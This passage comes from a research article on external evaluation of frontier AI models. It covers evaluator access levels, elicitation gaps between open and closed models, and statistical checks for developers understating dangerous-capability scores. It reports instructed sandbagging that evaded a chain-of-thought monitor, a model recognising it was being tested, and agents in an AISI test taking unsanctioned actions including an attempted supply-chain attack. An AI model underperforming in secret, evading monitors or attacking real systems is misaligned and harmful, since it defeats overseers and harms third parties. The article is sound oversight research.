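| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version, with visible chain of thought for two days | Three days |
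| UK AISI | Conduct in simulated cyber tests; how easily others can monitor the model | Raw chain of thought visible | "Limited" |

The Next Web reported that OpenAI's cyber filters were off when AISI tested how Astra behaved in simulations. AISI ran out of time for the part of its monitoring work in which the model acts over many steps.

Apollo found few cases of misbehaviour but didn't take this as substantial evidence about Astra in either direction. It had little time, and in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Apollo also had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison because it had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. Uneven access can therefore make it hard to compare two models from the same company, let alone an open model and a closed one.

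### A helpful-only version that a tester doesn't always use

SecureBio had the broadest access of the three, but it used the helpful-only version for only some of its tests. OpenAI reports that SecureBio ran its question sets on the ordinary pre-release version and left out any question that Astra refused. On one set, WCB, Astra scored 61.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%.

Astra may not know less biology than its predecessor. OpenAI found that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of OpenAI's own biology tests. If the same happened on WCB, the two models answered different sets of questions, and the ones Astra answered may have been harder. SecureBio could have checked this by running the helpful-only version on the full set. It did use that version for a task in which the model rebuilds biological AI tools from six published papers. Astra reached 83% of the published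 performance, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69%.

For its own question sets, OpenAI reports one score that counts refusals as failures and another that counts them as correct answers. On the 60-question Tacit Knowledge test, the scores are 63.3% and 90.0%, a gap equivalent to 16 refused or evasive answers. Dropping those questions, as SecureBio does, would give 38 correct out of 44, or 86%.

Whether Astra beats the expert baseline of 80% on this test depends on how refusals are treated. The two published scores are 1.65 apart in log-odds, so an analyst who used the lower one in the trend model could get a large negative residual from refusals alone. The higher score, which OpenAI calls a conservative upper bound, is the right one for deciding on safeguards. For a comparison with open models, a helpful-only score on all 60 questions would be better than either.

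Refusals matter much less on some other tests. In one, the model has to predict how well different coronavirus proteins let the virus enter cells. The ordinary Astra scored 0.42, and a helpful-only version scored 0.45. A tester without the helpful-only version would have only slightly underestimated the model's ability at this kind of technical prediction.

### Why reading the reasoning is a weak substitute for training

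Developers have been more willing to show testers a model's chain of thought than to let them fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues note that access to the chain of thought can help a tester distinguish a refusal, or deliberate underperformance, from a real limit on what the model can do. If a model writes "I should get this one wrong", the tester can detect the underperformance without fine-tuning.

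OpenAI's own experiments suggest this is becoming less dependable. Its researchers told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on WMDP, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. They also told the models to avoid detection. A monitor reading the chain of thought then caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberately wrong answers, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to underperform in secret.

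The result shows that a monitor could miss a drop of about 0.9 in log-odds. It doesn't show that Astra hides skills on its own initiative, because the researchers had instructed it to behave this way. Fine-tuning doesn't rely on what the model writes about its intentions, and it worked on most of the password-locked models. A tester who can read a model's reasoning but can't train it therefore has a weaker defence against sandbagging than one who can do both.

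### Three levels of access

To describe what a developer grants, Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it, and time. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and fine-tuning on the tester's own data. White-box access covers everything, including the activations and the gradients that training uses to adjust the model's parameters. Charnock and colleagues then combine the three aspects into access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3.

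| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, sampling controls, output probabilities | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning with the tester's own loss function |
| Information about internal tests | Statements about the results and elicitation techniques | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
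| Time | At least 20 business days | No more than AL1 | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, or models that pose low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Releases that depend on the evaluation results |

AL1 access would have been generous by 2025 standards, but it doesn't let testers train the model. The score they measure for a closed model therefore can't include gains from fine-tuning, while an open-weight model's score may. The size of the missing gain depends on how the developer trained the closed model. A tester with AL1 access could largely match the steps that mattered most for gpt-oss in biology, but could miss most of the knowledge that a developer had suppressed through unlearning.

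AL2 closes most of this gap. Its "unfiltered" fine-tuning lets the tester use examples that a commercial service would screen out, including examples of compliance with dangerous requests. A tester could then run the same supervised fine-tuning recipe on a closed model and an open one. Output probabilities also help, because the tester can use them to score a multiple-choice question even if the model refuses to answer.

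Charnock and colleagues don't list reinforcement learning separately, but they place fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that training minimises, in AL3. A tester who wants to reward a model for each captured flag would probably need something closer to AL3 than AL2. Matching an open model trained this way could therefore require a kind of access that, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator has yet tried on a closed model.

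They consider AL2 clearly within reach for the leading companies. Developers have already provided several parts of it at various times, such as supervised fine-tuning on custom data, control over sampling, and output probabilities. A tester evaluating a new frontier model would need all of these together before the model's release.

The access level alone isn't a sufficient record of elicitation. Charnock and colleagues write that testers at AL1 lack the time to repeat tests or design new ones, yet AL1 gives them at least 20 business days, as AL2 does. Charnock and colleagues also allow companies to mix levels, for instance by giving deep model access but little information. A published score should therefore come with a list of what the tester had and what they used. SecureBio's question sets show why the list should include both.

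### Model access and information answer different questions

With better model access, outsiders can learn more about the elicitation gain e in the residual formula, because they can measure how much a stronger method raises the score. Access doesn't directly reveal the understatement m, because even when outsiders beat a developer's score, the developer may never have run so strong a test.

Charnock and colleagues note that information about a developer's internal tests can show, for example, whether it evaluated fine-tuned versions of the model. At access level 3 (AL3), testers would see the full reports and transcripts, including any strong unpublished results. A developer could still leave out a run, but would have to hide that run from testers who were looking for it.

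AL1 offers much less, because the developer only makes statements about its tests. For example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance would expose an honest mistake, but it is a weak check on deliberate misreporting because it relies on the developer's own word.

Charnock and colleagues point out that the value of information depends on how much time testers have to use it. A tester with three days can't read hundreds of transcripts and also run experiments. They suggest that a developer who can't extend the testing period compensate with richer information or deeper access. Output probabilities, for instance, let testers get a precise result from fewer runs.

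### What the European code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) commits the companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code lets "appropriate" mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods, but doesn't say what each involves. They propose defining these as AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively. They add that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

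Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring signatories to provide at least AL1. The Code requires companies to give outsiders who monitor a released model access to the version with the fewest safety measures and to its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues argue that the same should apply to evaluations before release, since the security risks and costs are similar. The inference is sensible, but a company could reply that the Code requires this access only for monitoring after release.

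The Code provides weaker support for fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues conclude from its appendix on elicitation that signatories *may* provide extras such as fine-tuning with a custom loss function to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and undetected sandbagging. If they are right, a company could meet the Code's minimum requirements without giving outsiders any way to train its model.

Tying the minimum to best practice is also circular. Charnock and colleagues describe best practice as the techniques that model providers themselves accept as best. If no leading company gives outside testers fine-tuning access, that access doesn't become best practice, and the minimum doesn't rise. One or two companies that granted it routinely could raise the standard for the rest.

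The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than this, and many had given much less. Apollo had three days with Astra, at most 15% of that minimum. During a longer window, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so testers may evaluate a different version from the one it releases. The developer could give testers the final version for the last few days to rerun their main tests.

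### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access a tester needs therefore depends on the claim being tested. Access to the product is enough to test whether the public can get dangerous help from it. By the same logic, a tester would need to fine-tune a closed model before claiming that it is less capable than a fine-tuned open model.

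The standard also recommends that evaluators receive system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), training details, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. Charnock and colleagues report that the Forum recommends fine-tuning access when users can fine-tune the model. This recommendation follows from a concern with what users could do, and it is reasonable for that purpose.

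AEF-1's recommendation works badly for comparisons between open and closed models. OpenAI is withdrawing hosted fine-tuning and doesn't offer it for the GPT-6 models, so the recommendation wouldn't cover them. It would cover Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google's customers can tune. An evaluator relying on AEF-1 could therefore have a better claim to fine-tune an older Google model than OpenAI's newest one, even though the newest model's hidden capabilities matter most.

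### The developers' objections

Developers worry about theft, leaks, misuse and the demands on their staff. Charnock and colleagues describe how each could happen. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct internal parameters, and in some settings even the weights. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

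The risk of theft is greatest with the white-box tools in AL3. Fine-tuning on custom data, the step that contributes most to equal elicitation, carries less risk if the developer runs the training and returns only answers, because the tester never sees a gradient. AL2 includes output probabilities as well as fine-tuning, but a developer could withhold the probabilities and still allow fine-tuning.

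Fine-tuning raises other concerns. If the tester's data and methods for bypassing safeguards leaked, they could help an attacker. The tuned model may be more dangerous than any version the developer has released, and a dishonest evaluator could use it, or a helpful-only version, to plan a real cyberattack. Developers have good reason to limit and record who queries such models, though keeping this record conflicts with AISI's wish for tests without logging.

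An incident at AISI in 2026 showed that an honest evaluator can cause harm too. AISI reported that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and the developers' cyber filters were off. A later investigation focused on why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means compromising software that other people rely on.

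In a statement carried by Mobile Europe, AISI said that the internet access was intentional, so no model had escaped from its test environment. It also said that switching off filters had been common practice in frontier evaluations, and that the public can't buy the models in the configurations it tested. The incident is therefore limited evidence about ordinary products. But it strengthens the developers' case for supervising tests of unfiltered models, since a model can do the most damage in the configuration that best reveals a capability.

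A tester can, however, switch off the filters and still keep the model offline. Irregular says it tested Astra without access to the public internet. This may weaken elicitation on tasks where browsing helps, though browsing hardly mattered in the gpt-oss cyber tests. Clearer instructions also reduce the danger, but they don't replace disconnecting the machine. In AISI's simulations, Astra carried out malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

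### What each reply costs in independence

Developers and evaluators can reduce these risks in several ways, but each gives the developer some control over the evaluation.

| Arrangement | What the developer protects | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators work at the developer's site | Weights, data and documents stay on its premises | Control over equipment, hours and privacy |
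| Evaluators train the model through an interface | Weights stay on its servers | Proof of which model the interface trains and serves |
| Developer's staff run the evaluator's recipe | Outsiders need no access to training | Control over the training, and secrecy of the method |

Other industries routinely host inspectors on site, with document rooms, escorts and background checks, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that AI companies borrow these methods. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". Evaluators working on site can be given the deepest access with little risk that the weights will leak. But they depend on the developer for computers and working time, and its staff, if they watch the tests, can learn what the evaluators are looking for.

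Training through an interface is a better fit for most elicitation work. Tlaie and Farrell call access "de facto white-box" when evaluators can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. Simple fine-tuning needs much less access than that, and developers with a commercial service have already built most of what it requires. The evaluator has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the developer releases. Cryptographic tools could eventually prove this, but Charnock and colleagues expect that the tools must first become more efficient on large computations.

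In the third arrangement, the evaluator writes the training data and settings, and the developer's staff carry out the run. The gpt-oss review came close to this, since OpenAI changed its training in response to outside recommendations, though it chose which ones to follow. The main weakness is that a careless or half-hearted run gives the same result as a run on a model with no hidden skill, so the evaluator should at least receive the training log and be able to query the tuned model. Another weakness is that the developer sees the whole method and could use it to prepare its next model.

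Staff time is the easiest objection to meet. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate with evaluators, and that everyone follow a common standard such as AEF-1 so they don't have to negotiate terms each time. A developer that runs the evaluator's recipe itself exposes the least to outsiders, but will need more staff time than one that opens an interface.

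### Who decides what outsiders can publish

A tester with excellent access may still need permission to publish. OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. For its evaluation of GPT-5, METR reported that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, a condition that applied to no other report on METR's website at the time. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

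OpenAI's published contract excerpts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. One excerpt requires researchers to get OpenAI's written consent before publishing results, unless the results come from a generally available version. Developers normally don't release helpful-only versions to the public, so OpenAI can block results from the strongest elicitation, while outsiders can still publish results from weaker elicitation through the public API.

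OpenAI's power to hold back results could bias the published record even if the company never abuses it. Suppose a helpful-only version of a model scores well above the figure the developer announced, and the company withholds the result because the details are hazardous. Readers will see only the lower scores from the public version, which seem to confirm the announcement. A fair agreement would let the evaluator publish the score and describe the access and elicitation behind it, and would let the developer remove only details that would help an attacker.

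Announcing the tests beforehand would also help. The AI Security Institute writes down its methods, its elicitation protocol and the form of its headline claims before it receives a model. If evaluators published a short version of such a plan, readers would notice when a planned score was missing.

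## Study designs that separate elicitation from misreporting

An analyst has to know which model received more elicitation before correcting a comparison for the difference. The table lists the elicitation each model received in the main cases.

| Comparison | Open models | Closed models | Side the mismatch favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues: gpt-oss and o3, biology | Refusals removed, browsing, specialist training | Refusals removed, browsing | Open, probably slightly |
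| Wallace and colleagues: gpt-oss and o4-mini | Refusals removed | Refusals removed with the same data | Neither |
| Yong and colleagues: Kimi K2.5 and two closed models | Refusals removed by fine-tuning | Public API | Open |
| SaferAI: GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 | As released, no refusals | Public access, with too many refusals to finish one benchmark | Open, strongly |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2 and US models | As released | Filters off, refusal training active | Close to even |
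| AISI: two open models and the closed frontier | Standard set-up, nothing specific to open models | Standard set-up, safeguards not described | Probably closed, slightly |
| UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 and US models | Hosted version, few tests | Filters off, more tests | Unclear |
| Le and colleagues: password-locked open models | Each model with weak and strong elicitation | None | Neither, since the true score is known |

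Which model the mismatch favours depends on the tester's access. Testers with only public access tend to understate the closed model's capabilities, while a government institute that gets the filters switched off may slightly understate the open model's. No single correction would therefore work for every comparison. Adding 0.5 in log-odds to every closed model's score might improve SaferAI's comparison, but it would probably make AISI's worse.

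A change in the estimated lag between open and closed models can be more reliable than the individual estimates. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in July 2026. If its set-up understated open models' capabilities about equally in both periods, both estimates are somewhat too long, but the lag probably did shrink.

### Fine-tuning the closed model

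The most direct solution is to fine-tune the open and closed models with the same recipe. The evaluator writes the recipe and applies it to the open models, then applies it to the closed model or has the developer's staff do so. The elicitation gains in the residual formula should then roughly cancel.

Testing the closed model twice, once with the developer's stated method and once with the full recipe, helps separate weak elicitation from misreporting. Suppose the developer published 64.6%, as in the earlier illustrations. If the evaluator gets about 64.6% with the stated method and 76.9% with the full recipe, the developer reported honestly but elicited weakly. If the evaluator already gets 76.9% with the stated method, weak elicitation can't explain the published score, so either the score or the description of the method is wrong.

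The same elicitation method may suit one model better than another. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, asks evaluators to score every model in the same way. But it lets them vary prompts and settings when they want to know what a model can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's ability.

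Training data raises the same problem. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on another model's solutions to hacking challenges, it also tried a version that gpt-oss had reworded, in case the unfamiliar style hindered training. Neither version helped, but the precaution was sensible. A fair design gives each model the same budget for finding a good training recipe, even if the final recipes differ.

The search for a recipe also needs tasks that don't count toward the final score. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of a test's items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On a 200-task test, that leaves 40 to 60 tasks for the final score. At a score of about 65%, the standard error is 0.27 in log-odds with 60 tasks, compared with 0.15 with all 200. Tuning on tasks from outside the test avoids this loss of precision because all 200 remain available for the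 final score.

### Limiting what the open models receive

If the developer won't allow fine-tuning, the evaluator can instead limit the open models to the same kinds of prompt, the same tools and the same number of attempts as the closed model received, and fit the trend line only to the resulting scores. The evaluator can do this with few resources and without anyone's permission.

The right limits on eliciting the open models depend on where the closed model's score came from. If an outsider measured it through the public API, the open models should be tested only with methods that API allows. If the developer measured it on a helpful-only version with twelve attempts per task, the open models should have their refusals removed and get twelve attempts too. The evaluator can copy the developer's method only if the developer has described it.

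Limiting the open models makes the comparison fairer, but it also lowers the estimate of worst-case risk. An attacker who downloads an open model doesn't have to respect the evaluator's limits. CAISI acknowledges the same problem in its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, which used only prompts, by calling the results a lower bound on misuse. An evaluator who limits the open models should therefore publish a second score, with full elicitation, for decisions about release.

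### Measuring the difference on open models

The evaluator can also test the same open models both ways, with the full recipe and with the restricted one, and use the average difference to correct the closed model's residual:

remaining shortfall = original shortfall − average (full score − restricted score).

In the earlier illustration, an honest developer's score fell 0.6 log-odds below the trend. If the trend model's predictions have a standard error of 0.3, that shortfall is two standard errors, enough for many analysts to call the score anomalous.

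Now suppose that tests on open models put the elicitation difference at 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2. Subtracting it leaves a shortfall of 0.1. The correction adds its own uncertainty, and if the two errors are independent, the combined error is

√(0.3² + 0.2²) = √0.13 ≈ 0.36.

The remaining 0.1 is less than a third of one standard error, so the developer's report is not anomalous.

By the same two-standard-error rule, a remaining shortfall would stand out only if it reached about 0.72, which corresponds to an original shortfall of about 1.22. The trend model predicted a score of 76.9% for this closed model, or 66.8% after the correction. The developer's reported score would have looked suspicious only if it had been just under 50% or lower.

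If a developer understated its score by 0.6, or about 12 percentage points in the earlier illustration, the corrected check would therefore flag the understatement only a little over a third of the time.

Checking several models from one developer reduces only part of the error. With five models, the trend error of their average falls to about 0.13 if the individual errors are independent. But all five corrections rely on the same estimate of 0.5, so averaging doesn't reduce that estimate's error of 0.2. The combined error is 0.24, which would let the evaluator detect an average shortfall of about 0.48. To detect much smaller shortfalls, the evaluator would have to test more open models both ways.

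The 0.2 is also the error of an average, and one closed model may gain much more or less than the average open model. If the estimate came from ten open models, a standard error of 0.2 implies that their individual differences had a standard deviation of about 0.6. Allowing for that much variation would raise the combined error to about 0.7 and double the shortfall needed to stand out. The 0.7 is a cautious figure, since part of the variation is measurement noise and the trend error may already include some of it.

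### Whether the difference carries over to closed models

The correction assumes that the closed model would gain about as much from the full recipe as the open models did. Heavy earlier training could reduce the gain, as it apparently did for gpt-oss in cyber, and developers probably train their leading closed models at least as heavily as gpt-oss.

In that case, the correction is too large and can hide misreporting. Suppose the closed model would gain only 0.1 from the full recipe. Then 0.1 of the original 0.6 shortfall would come from elicitation and 0.5 from understatement. Subtracting the correction of 0.5 would still leave 0.1, and the developer would appear honest.

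Stronger safeguards could have the opposite effect. If the developer has trained the model to refuse requests or has suppressed some of its knowledge, fine-tuning could raise the score much more than it does for a typical open model. With a true elicitation difference of 1.3, an honest developer would still be 0.8 short after the correction, and the analyst would wrongly flag it.

There is little reason to expect one figure to fit every model. The AI Security Institute calls current elicitation methods "poorly transferable across models and tasks". Le and colleagues told five open models to answer incorrectly, then tried to undo this with a simple edit to the models' activations. The edit recovered from 24% of the lost accuracy on one model to all of it on another.

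Evaluators can test the assumption by choosing open models that differ in how much training and what safeguards they received, then checking whether the elicitation difference changes with either. They can also try to predict the difference for one developer's open models from the differences measured on other developers' open models. If those predictions fail, a prediction for a closed model is unlikely to work either.

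A model that starts out closed and later becomes open allows a more direct test. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 as a hosted model before Moonshot released its weights. An evaluator could now fine-tune K3, repeat the tests and see how much capability the first round missed. But K3 had few safeguards against cyber misuse, so the result might not apply to a model such as Opus 4.7.

### Adding elicitation to the trend model

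With a record of how each model was elicited, an analyst can estimate the effect of elicitation as part of the trend. A simple version is

reported score = a + b·x + c₁·F + c₂·H + c₃·ln(k) − m + noise.

F is 1 if the tester fine-tuned the model for the task and 0 otherwise. H is 1 if the tester removed the model's refusals and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of attempts. The three c terms replace the single elicitation gain e, and the analyst estimates them from the data.

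This works only if the data include enough variation in fine-tuning. If testers fine-tuned every open model and no closed one, F only marks which models are open. The estimate of c₁ will include any understatement by the closed developers, and the identification problem returns. Including some open models both with and without fine-tuning solves this, though the analyst still has to assume that fine-tuning helps closed models as much as it helps open ones.

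Developers' choices can also bias the estimates. If a developer works harder on elicitation when its first score looks low, strong elicitation will often accompany weak results and appear less effective than it is. Evaluators can avoid this bias on open models by choosing at random which ones get stronger elicitation.

Some evaluators already publish much of the information such a model needs. For GLM-5.2, CAISI listed the safeguards, the scaffold and the budget for each agentic test. The PortBench budget, for example, was one million weighted tokens, where text GLM-5.2 wrote counted in full and text it read counted for much less.

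Developers' reports are patchier. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation. It found some details for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 mentioned helpful-only versions, scaffolds and prompting but didn't specify which tests used them, so an analyst couldn't fill in F or H for any score.

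The record also has to identify the version of the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both o1 and o3. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio required them to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An analyst who mixed the two versions could wrongly conclude that a low score on the harder version was understated, or that a high score on the easier version came from better elicitation.

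### Evidence that points to misreporting

A shortfall that persists under matched elicitation is more suspicious than one that disappears, but noise or specialisation could still explain it. If the developer's models also fall short on similar tests that don't affect policy, specialisation is the more likely cause.

The evaluator's own mistakes may also explain a difference between its score and the developer's. The International Network warns that software bugs or reduced numerical precision can weaken a model, and advises evaluators to compare their results with the developer's and investigate large differences. This helps to find faults, but an evaluator who adjusts the set-up until it reproduces the developer's score can no longer use it to check that score. It is better to check the set-up on general tests, as CAISI did with science and mathematics questions, and then keep it unchanged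 for the dangerous-capability tests. Most faults lower a score, so they are unlikely to explain why an evaluator's score is higher than the developer's.

A shortfall that appears only near a policy threshold is stronger evidence of a deliberately low score. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 65% on a certain test. Its models fit the trend on every other test, but on this one they repeatedly score 63% or 64% when the trend predicts 75%. A poor scaffold would probably have lowered the other agentic scores too, so the pattern suggests that someone was aiming for a result below 65%.

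This pattern still doesn't prove false reporting. The developer may have trained the model to lose exactly the knowledge the test measures, or may have stopped looking for better elicitation once the score was safely below the threshold. Outsiders often can't look for the pattern because developers keep thresholds private or describe them vaguely. Reed and colleagues examined reports on three leading models from spring 2025, and none of the reports stated concretely which results would overturn its conclusions about chemical and biological risk.

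The strongest evidence of misreporting is a conflict between the published score and the developer's own logs. If a valid final run scored 76.9% in those logs and the developer published 64.6% for the same test and method, an auditor can identify the problem without a trend model. A higher score in the logs isn't enough by itself, because it may come from a debugging run, from tasks used to tune the prompts, or from a run in which the model found the answers online. The International Network recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final and keeping its settings with the log. Those labels would help an auditor tell a legitimately discarded run from a suppressed result.

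### When weak elicitation is itself a fault

A developer can report its results accurately and still have tested its model too weakly. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the elicitation that likely misusers could achieve. A signatory may therefore fall short of the Code if it only prompts a model that attackers could fine-tune, even if it reports the results accurately.

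Whether a developer tested hard enough depends on what it could reasonably have done and on what attackers could do. The developer of a closed model has full access to it, so it can't blame weak elicitation on the limits of an API.

### Standards for reporting elicitation

The most detailed published proposal is the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). It has three criteria for elicitation, each with a minimum standard and a higher standard for full credit.

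| Criterion | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, and whether one matches the released model | An estimate of any difference in capability from the released model |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get past them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't |
| Elicitation methods | Prompts, sampling, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | Training data, prompt design, token or time limits, sampling settings |

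The checklist also includes the number of questions a model refused, if refusals affected the result. Readers could then calculate the range of possible scores without refusals. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing versions with and without safeguards, partly because helpful-only training can damage a model. In one OpenAI report, the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests. The effect of H in the trend model could therefore be negative.

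None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues checked gave full details of elicitation. All three predate the checklist, so they show what developers disclosed without it but can't show whether it works.

Some secrecy is reasonable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a proposal from an industry body, would limit in-depth methods and high-level descriptions of model enhancements to trusted organisations, and would restrict training data further. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave out sensitive details if it gave them to an independent third party whose statement appeared in the report. Under either arrangement, the public would lack some of the data needed to fit a trend model that includes elicitation, but a body such as CAISI or AISI could fit one privately and publish the residuals.

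Carro, Burnell and colleagues set out a protocol in *PREP-Eval* for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it afterwards. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to a series on evaluation practice, ISED asks evaluators to state what their test is for and to document metrics, datasets and procedures.

STREAM and the International Network's guidance give the least coverage to areas where many of the comparisons between open and closed models are made. The first version of STREAM applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. The Network's guidance leaves problems specific to agentic tests to other documents. Both therefore largely leave out hacking tasks on which a scaffold can change the score by 15 points.

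Under results, STREAM asks developers to report scores from alternative test conditions, which may be the most useful item for separating elicitation from misreporting. If a developer published its closed model's score with prompts alone next to the score after full elicitation, outsiders would have an estimate of the difference for that model instead of borrowing one from open models. They could also repeat the prompt-only test through the API, if the safeguards allowed it, and check at least that score.
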